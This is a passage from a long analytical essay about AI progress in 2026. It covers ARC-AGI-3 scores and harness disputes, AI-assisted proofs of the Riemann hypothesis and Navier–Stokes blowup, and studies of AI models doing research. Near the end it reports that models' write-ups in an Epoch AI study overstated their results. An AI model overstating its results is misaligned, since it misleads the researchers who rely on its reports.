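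Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a developer who studies the public ones learns little about the rest.

### How people did

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports a human score of 100%, which means only that someone could finish each game. ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a testing center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished.

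A typical human player did much worse than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

momom2, who commented on the paper in an online forum, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. The complaint is partly right, since the contrast makes people look more reliable than they were. But even the average tester did far better than any leading model of the time.

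### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes. For each completed level:

level score = (median person's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Squaring increases the penalty for trial and error. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The equation printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both set the maximum at 115%.

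Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and an unfinished level scores zero. Here is an invented game, with five levels to keep the arithmetic short:

| Level (and weight) | Median person's actions | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (limited from 156%) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% |
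| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% |

The score for the game is (1 × 115 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 56.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 41%. Scores for unfinished games are capped, so an AI that completes four of the five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes. The overall score is the average across all games.

The rule takes its median only from people who completed the level, so an AI that matches it has matched a typical successful player. The rule also counts only actions that affect the game, so an AI can reason for any length of time before each move without affecting its score. The score therefore measures one part of Chollet's definition, how much experience of a new task a system needs, but not how much knowledge and computation the system brings to the task.

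The Foundation originally used the second-best player for comparison. In April 2026 it switched to the median player, partly because one lucky run could otherwise set the standard for a level. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Below 1%

In March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% under the revised rule. The next two models scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 runs by those two models.

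The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't see what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it. It never put the two together, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. They described unfamiliar screens as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, then wasted moves acting on the comparison. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. We would expect this from a system with mostly crystallized intelligence.

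Finishing one level of a game didn't always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves, even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept using the same theory and clicking on the targets.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often produced the right theory but didn't commit to it. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to considering whether the game was Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

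### From 1.5% to 100%

Scores rose quickly after that:

| Model | When in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about June | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
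| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects, while its predecessor had treated them as pictures. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

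GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In one game with adjustable bars, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to describe a sequence of changes to the bars of colors 8 and 10. ARC Prize found these notes more precise than any it had seen from a model. They describe what each control does and combine the controls into a plan, which is what models most often failed to do in the spring.

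With OpenAI's settings and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But the human testers earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session and nothing extra for using few actions, so they had more reason to play fast than to save actions. A person with hours to think about each game might have used fewer.

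The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the Foundation's annual results. They show that models from more than one company now achieve near-perfect scores.

### The two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a test. The Foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple and is the same for every company's model. On each turn, the model reasons privately, then replies with a move and any notes for later. On the next turn it can read its earlier replies but not its earlier reasoning.

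OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this had held the company's models back. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 screens, but some games take hundreds of moves.

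OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

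This makes the failures in the spring somewhat harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 tended to reopen questions it had already answered, but even a good reasoner might do that if it kept losing its train of thought. Much of the failure behind Sol's 7.8% also came from the harness, though The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had presented the score as a failure at the kind of intelligence that Chollet calls "fluid, not crystallized".

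The Foundation then tested Astra with both its standard harness and one that used OpenAI's two settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

### Whether the higher score belongs to the model

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points to the bottom row, where Astra ran with reasoning set to "none" and OpenAI's settings on. It beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points. The software around the model affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

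The Foundation also has reason to prefer the standard harness, because deciding what to write down is part of learning. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness, which Astra couldn't do reliably.

On the other hand, the settings contain no information about the games. They store the model's earlier observations and reasoning, and the same model makes every decision. The Foundation didn't ask its human testers to forget their reasoning after each move and continue from their notes. If it had, they would surely have scored lower too, and we wouldn't have concluded that they lacked fluid intelligence.

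Other harnesses do contribute ideas. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and plan with it. People thus supplied the scientific method, which is much of what the test is meant to measure. With this harness, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games, although Opus 4.8 alone had scored only 1.5% on the semi-private ones. The researchers also reran games on which a model had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

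A harness built around particular games may not work on others. In an experiment reported in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, researchers at Duke University designed a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game they hadn't seen, but left it at 0% on another.

Chollet proposed a similar standard in July, before Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided testers report them clearly. That standard seems right, and under it the 99.9% score counts as Astra's own.

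Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, Sol. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 99.9%, and intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, noticed that OpenAI's launch material gave an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the same settings. Both are very large improvements for two months. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% makes Astra look 13 times better than Sol, but it isn't fair because the two scores came from different setups.

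### Practice on similar games

If the score is Astra's own, it could still come from practice. The Foundation has described how a developer could prepare a model for a test like this without seeing the private questions. The developer has a model generate and solve new puzzles in the same style, uses an automatic check to keep the correct solutions, and trains the model on those. After millions of rounds, little in the real test would be new to the model.

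The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and the Foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or say what the digits stood for. In its reasoning, Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits. The pairing of digits with colors is arbitrary, so Gemini must have learned it from ARC material.

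That is good evidence that Gemini recognized the format, but not that it had memorized the answers. Someone who has done many crosswords recognizes the format and still has to solve each one. The Foundation reports nothing similar for Astra. Recognizing the format would probably help less in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who recognizes the grid and the keys still doesn't know what the keys do in a particular game.

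There is some evidence of training on similar games, but it concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type.

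Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by less than its ARC score implied. So practice may explain part of Opus 5's gain, and could explain part of Astra's too. OpenAI hasn't published the training data needed to check.

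The Foundation's contests show how much preparation can raise scores. Entrants may build systems specifically for the test, but the systems must run offline. In December, the winning entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, higher than Astra had scored in the standard harness. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A system that small can't have much general knowledge or ability, so a moderate score on grid puzzles doesn't require much of either.

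The contest scores make practice a plausible explanation for a high score, but it is a less plausible explanation for Astra's near-perfect score. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, and Astra completed nearly all of them in fewer moves than people needed. If this was the result of practice, Astra must have learned how to investigate an unfamiliar game rather than what to do in particular games. That skill is some way toward the fluid end of the continuum between crystallized and fluid intelligence, though it may work only in games.

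### Heavy computation

Another possibility is that Astra used computation in place of insight. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas a human tester cost about $13 per game plus the $5 bonus for finishing. Once a program has the rules of a small game, it can search thousands of move sequences for the shortest solution, as a chess program does.

The winner of a 2025 preview contest used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions in search of a solution. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Searching by trial and error during play makes a score near 100% almost impossible, because every wasted move lowers the score.

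It is more plausible that Astra searched in its reasoning, but it could do this only after working out the rules, and working out the rules is the part of the task that most resembles fluid intelligence. Search could explain why Astra used half as many moves as people, but not how it understood the games.

The scores at different levels of effort also count against this explanation. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, so it hardly benefited from thinking longer before each move. Even at the "none" level, the model may have done some reasoning, since it could still write out its thoughts in its replies. More effort mostly did help in the standard harness, where Astra had to keep rebuilding its understanding from notes.

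Astra's use of computation matters for cost and for any definition of intelligence that counts computation as well as experience. But we don't usually say that a person who solved a new problem by thinking about it for a long time used less fluid intelligence than someone who solved it quickly.

### Small, closed worlds

The games are much simpler than most situations where people need to reason. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing happens until the player moves, there are only a few kinds of move, and someone has made sure that a solution exists. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games leave out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

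These limits restrict what we can conclude from Astra's success, though they don't explain how it succeeded. A scientist usually can't undo an experiment, may get a different result on the second try, and has no guarantee that the question has an answer. ARC-AGI-3 provides no evidence about whether Astra could cope with those conditions.

The games are also short. When people finished one, they took a median of about eight minutes. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, so it must have learned each game in context. This result shows that a fixed network can learn unfamiliar rules and build on them over several levels. It doesn't contradict Byrnes, whose doubts concern subjects that take people weeks or years to learn.

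### Predictions and reactions

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, which made the test, called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and real progress toward generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

This is mostly consistent with the Foundation's earlier position. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had said that the gap between AI and people would keep changing and would need new tests. But the Foundation had made a stronger claim about failure. When it released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It thus treated a low score as decisive and a high one as only encouraging. A test can work this way, because a system that can't do what ordinary people do isn't generally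 intelligent, while one that can might still lack other abilities.

The Foundation acknowledged that one of its predictions was wrong. It had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. But once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The model also learned dozens of games designed to make prior knowledge useless, which makes it harder to believe the paper's claim that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to existing knowledge.

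The Foundation also changed its policy on harnesses. In the spring, it planned to use none for the official leaderboard, but by September it was reporting scores both with and without them. The same paper had predicted, however, that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in companies' own systems, and keeping a model's reasoning between turns is arguably an example.

In March, before Astra, Chollet said that a true AGI would eventually solve the test because ordinary people can, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He did not say that any system that solved it would be an AGI, but he did describe general intelligence as the ability to face any new task and solve it without help. He also argued that the low scores weren't just an effect of the simple harness, though the harness was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's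 low scores. In July, also before Astra, he said that the Foundation had gone back and forth with OpenAI over how best to test its models, and he welcomed the company's solution.

Gary Marcus had objected to the excitement over o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 because the model hadn't taken the test cold, as a person would. He was more positive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), calling the model impressive and its results "extraordinarily vindicating", though he described his reaction as very tentative. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes looked to him like exactly that.

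Marcus can fairly claim support for the view that such models are useful. The notes are weaker support for his longstanding belief that developers need to combine neural networks with separate symbolic systems, because Astra may have learned to write the notes through ordinary training. Marcus himself complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works.

He also denied that success on ARC was proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought the main question was how robustly it could build these models. He had set one standard in advance, in a late 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten difficult tasks. As far as he knew in September, no AI had yet done any of them.

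The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones, which the Foundation calls the "invention gap". The Foundation has always said that it would keep making harder tests, so it would be unfair to accuse it of moving the goalposts. But it hasn't said what score on any of them would be enough.

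## New proofs, new concepts and research

Unlike ARC games, which their designers knew how to win, the mathematical problems that AI solved in the autumn of 2026 had no known answers. A model could not have copied the answers, but it may have trained on every technique it needed to find them. To judge how much reasoning these results took, we have to ask who supplied the approach, how much searching the AI did and how anyone could tell that it had succeeded.

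### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,627. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is roughly that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

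The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions about such proofs that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written program found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

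Alpöge supplied the starting point. He says in the announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*) that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and "guided us to the right situation" for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line." His six-week timeline begins on October 6 with a related result that OpenAI had just published. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

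The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spread out. All the zeros that matter should lie on a single line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. Take a certain sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The remainder stays below about √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers, each running from some Y to Y^1.5 (from 10,000 to a million, for example).
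2. A zero to the right of the line would push the remainder above that limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there are no zeros there.
3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Mathematicians already understood the last two parts well. The hard part is the limit in step 1, and Alpöge describes his argument for it as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

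Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "many times over". Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. They chained these lifts together, and Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum up to X, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

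### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up in the version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the effort began on September 1, after the company's researchers heard rumors that two Millennium problems had fallen. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents had a solution after 88 hours. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and written some 130 billion tokens, the equivalent of about a million books. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. According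 to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars."

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately toward the same result. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model.

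Whoever is right about that, people had already published the strategy that Alpöge and Buckmaster were using. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. Starting from a flow that works, you add a small, rapidly varying ripple:

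N(u + ripple) = f + correction

The existing flow amplifies the ripple, which takes over just before the moment of blowup. Then you add a finer ripple to the new flow, and so on forever. The trick is to choose ripples that grow large while the corrections to the force stay tiny. If each round doubled the top speed and needed a tenth as much extra force as the round before, the speed would grow without limit, but the total force would never exceed 1.12 times its original size. (Keeping the force smooth takes more care than this.)

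Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote this explanation the day before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge and Buckmaster had just used a variant of the method on three simpler equations, and he thought it had a "high likelihood" of extending to Navier–Stokes. So experts already knew of a promising approach, though nobody had published a complete proof for Navier–Stokes that used it.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the harder version, in which no outside force acts, with a lot of help from AI. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof also took one of the expected paths. It starts with an approximate solution found by computer, then proves that an exact one lies nearby.

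### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation because every point on that line stays on it. Every square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows has an invariant subspace. For decades nobody knew whether the same was true of every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space.

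On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones (the whole space and the single point at zero). The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

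Of the three results, this one looks least like the work of a person with an AI assistant. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so this kind of answer was not completely new. The result is also a counterexample, one of the two types Schneier found among the year's earlier results. But its five pages leave little room for checking many cases one by one, though we can't tell from them how many constructions failed before this one.

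### How much search can explain

With 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens, it's tempting to put the Navier–Stokes result down to search. On this reading, AI tries an enormous number of arguments, an automatic check throws out the bad ones, and whatever is left is a proof. Suppose that a proof depends on 20 choices in a row, and that each of 10,000 agents can try one option or one complete sequence per second. These numbers are invented, but they show what search can and can't do:

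| Situation | Attempts needed | Time for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options at each step | 10²⁰ | about 300 million years |
| Two options at each step | about a million | under 2 minutes |
| Ten options, but every bad one is obvious at once | 200 | about 20 seconds, because each step has to wait for the one before |

The last row shows why automatic checking helps so much in programming, where a test can often catch a bad change at once. In mathematics, Lean does only part of this job. It rejects steps that don't follow, but it accepts true statements that lead nowhere, and many wrong turns in a proof are of that kind. An agent needs good judgment to narrow ten options to two, and without it no realistic number of agents would be enough.

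The order of events at OpenAI also counts against a simple version of the search explanation. The agents reached their solution before the Lean work, so they must have relied heavily on their own assessment of arguments in ordinary mathematical language. AI models have become good at assessing such arguments. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different, 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

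Automatic checks probably matter more earlier, during reinforcement learning, when a model can develop its judgment. A skeptic could call that judgment crystallized intelligence, since a mathematician's sense of which approach will work also comes largely from experience. But it would be a very flexible kind if it can guide a search on a problem no one has solved.

OpenAI's effort shows that scale alone isn't enough. It covered every open Millennium problem, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. These included the Riemann hypothesis, but the company announced no proof of it. Two months later one mathematician, Alpöge, proved it with Claude. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and Alpöge could build on OpenAI's October result, but it suggests that expert guidance replaced a lot of search.

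### New proofs and new concepts

A proof can settle a question without teaching anyone much. A good concept is useful beyond the problem it came from, because it makes other proofs shorter or shows that two subjects are connected. Tao calls solving problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding. In a post from September 3, days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He said the problem's value never lay in direct applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work.

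His worry has some basis. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match its written proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem holds may be studying a different argument from the one in Lean.

Nothing mathematicians have said about the Navier–Stokes work suggests that AI contributed a new concept. People came up with the main strategy for the forced version and the general plan for the unforced one. OpenAI's model also relied partly on human ideas to resolve the unit distance conjecture in May. Quanta Magazine quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

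The work on the zeta function is more promising. In August, three months before the full proof, an unreleased version of Claude made unplanned progress on the function's zeros after being asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved, but quoted James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, who said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide." Anthropic more modestly presented the result as an example of AI extending mathematicians' own ideas in surprising ways.

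*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao as saying in March, before the proof appeared, that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. On a first look, Tao thought Alpöge's proof used the full power of two large existing fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. That sounds like a connection rather than a new type of mathematics. The long chain of theta lifts could turn out to be a new concept if it gives number theorists a general substitute for Stepanov's repeated zeros. But Alpöge led Claude to the point where the chain was needed, so it would be hard to credit the idea to either of them alone.

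So far hardly anyone can judge the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright.

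Understanding may progress quickly, however. On November 25, someone posted a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Alpöge had expected large simplifications and said he might have built "lots of strange suboptimal choices" into the argument. The length of the original proof is therefore a poor guide to how deep its ideas are.

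Cattell defined fluid ability as the power to see relations between any items, new or old. Seeing that a technique from one field solves a problem in another fits that definition well, provided that nobody had already pointed out the relation. So these proofs can be recombinations and still show reasoning, though people who call them recombination usually mean it as a reason to doubt that AI reasoned. Every proof is a recombination in some sense, because all theorems follow logically from what people already know. The important questions are how far apart the pieces were and how much help AI had in finding them.

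The three results differ on that question. The pieces of the Navier–Stokes proof seem to have been closely related, and experts had already suggested how to combine them. The Riemann proof combined pieces that were only distantly related, but an expert guided Claude. The invariant subspace counterexample had the least reported human guidance, so mathematicians' analysis of where its construction came from will be especially informative.

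### What the skeptics expected

Tsvi didn't include theorem proving in his list of things AI probably wouldn't do soon, so none of this directly contradicts the list. He asked for many interesting concepts from AI working on its own, and one possible concept found with an expert's help falls well short of that.

The results do count somewhat against his explanation of earlier successes, that AI does well where progress comes from grinding. A 17-million-line proof might seem to fit that explanation, but the 76,000-line version fits less well, and the five-page counterexample hardly fits at all. If he now says that these problems needed less general intelligence than people thought, that will be another missing update, though it might be correct. Mathematicians can help test it over the next few years by seeing whether they use ideas from these proofs in their own work.

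Byrnes's position is harder to compare with the evidence. He doubts that models can add to what people have written, though in the literal sense they have now added a great deal. His more careful claim is that a network with fixed weights can't keep building new concepts on top of one another for years. The Riemann proof took six weeks, involved a person throughout, and relied heavily on concepts already in the literature.

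It does suggest that Byrnes's limit, which he placed somewhere between a minute and a century of work by brilliant people, is well beyond a minute. Claude helped build an argument of more than a million linked definitions and results, far more than fits in any prompt. Later parts depended on earlier ones that existed only in writing. Byrnes could answer, as he did about expert programming, that someone who had read enough could do this without learning anything new, but no human expert had done it.

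Yudkowsky, who worries about AI rather than doubting its abilities, thinks the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain away than earlier results. Mowshowitz reports him saying that people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is weaker here because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He is right that this rules out one kind of selection, but people had also named chess in advance, and it needed much less general intelligence than they had expected.

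Mathematicians have compared AI's results in mathematics to its earlier successes in games. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Buckmaster as calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers the comparison to Move 37, the move by AlphaGo that astonished Go professionals in 2016. Both comparisons can support either side of the debate, because the programs surpassed the best human players but their skill didn't extend beyond their games.

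Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence that proves the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models will struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including research on AI itself. Studies of AI research are therefore a useful next test, because that work involves plenty of programming, but no program can determine whether a finding is interesting or an explanation is right.

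### Research without an automatic check

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Human researchers had recently published a method that worked well, but neither model had seen it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results.

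This withheld-knowledge test avoids the main weakness of asking a small model trained on old books to discover relativity. Epoch AI could test leading models because the idea was newer than their training data. The results look bad for the view that these models reason well about new problems, but two things weaken that conclusion. Most human researchers given the same task and budget probably wouldn't have invented the method either. Two newer models that already knew about the method also did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must lie in making the idea work, not just in having it.

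In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering for both. The original authors judged the agents' results and rejected them both times. Two studies is a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly, though they also knew better than anyone what a good answer would involve.

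*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, gives a much more favorable picture. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. Opus's experiments were 2.3 times as computationally efficient as those in the best human attempt on each problem, which means Opus needed about 43 hours of computer time for every 100 that the expert needed.

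The three findings are compatible, partly because the researchers tested different models at different times. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their problems had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, models would have overtaken the best expert attempts only around mid-2026, about when Kirgis and colleagues published.

A bigger reason is that the studies measured different parts of research. A researcher who chooses experiments well can save a lot of computation by dropping weak options early and testing the most informative ones first. That takes judgment, but the options can all be fairly familiar. Epoch AI's task required a new method, and a researcher who is excellent at choosing among known methods can use up a whole budget without thinking of one. Mathematicians make a similar distinction between finding a proof and finding a concept.

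The studies also differ in how much a model had to judge. In *TasteVal*, the problem was already set and another program ran the experiments. Kirgis's agents had to carry a project through to a result that experts would accept, so one serious mistake in the design or interpretation could make the project fail, however good the engineering was. Lean would have caught a comparable mistake in a proof. The exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's study suggest that models don't reliably catch such mistakes in their own research, and a model that has judged its result a success has no reason to keep looking for a better idea.

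## What the argument implies for forecasts of general intelligence

Tsvi wants his argument to change how people plan. He thinks that those working to reduce the risk of human extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if general intelligence arrives within ten years, and he set out to show that this isn't extremely likely. But "models mostly copied their skill" is a claim about the past. Getting from there to a later date takes several more claims:

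1. Models got most of their skill from human data.
2. Past gains in skill therefore came mostly from more and better data.
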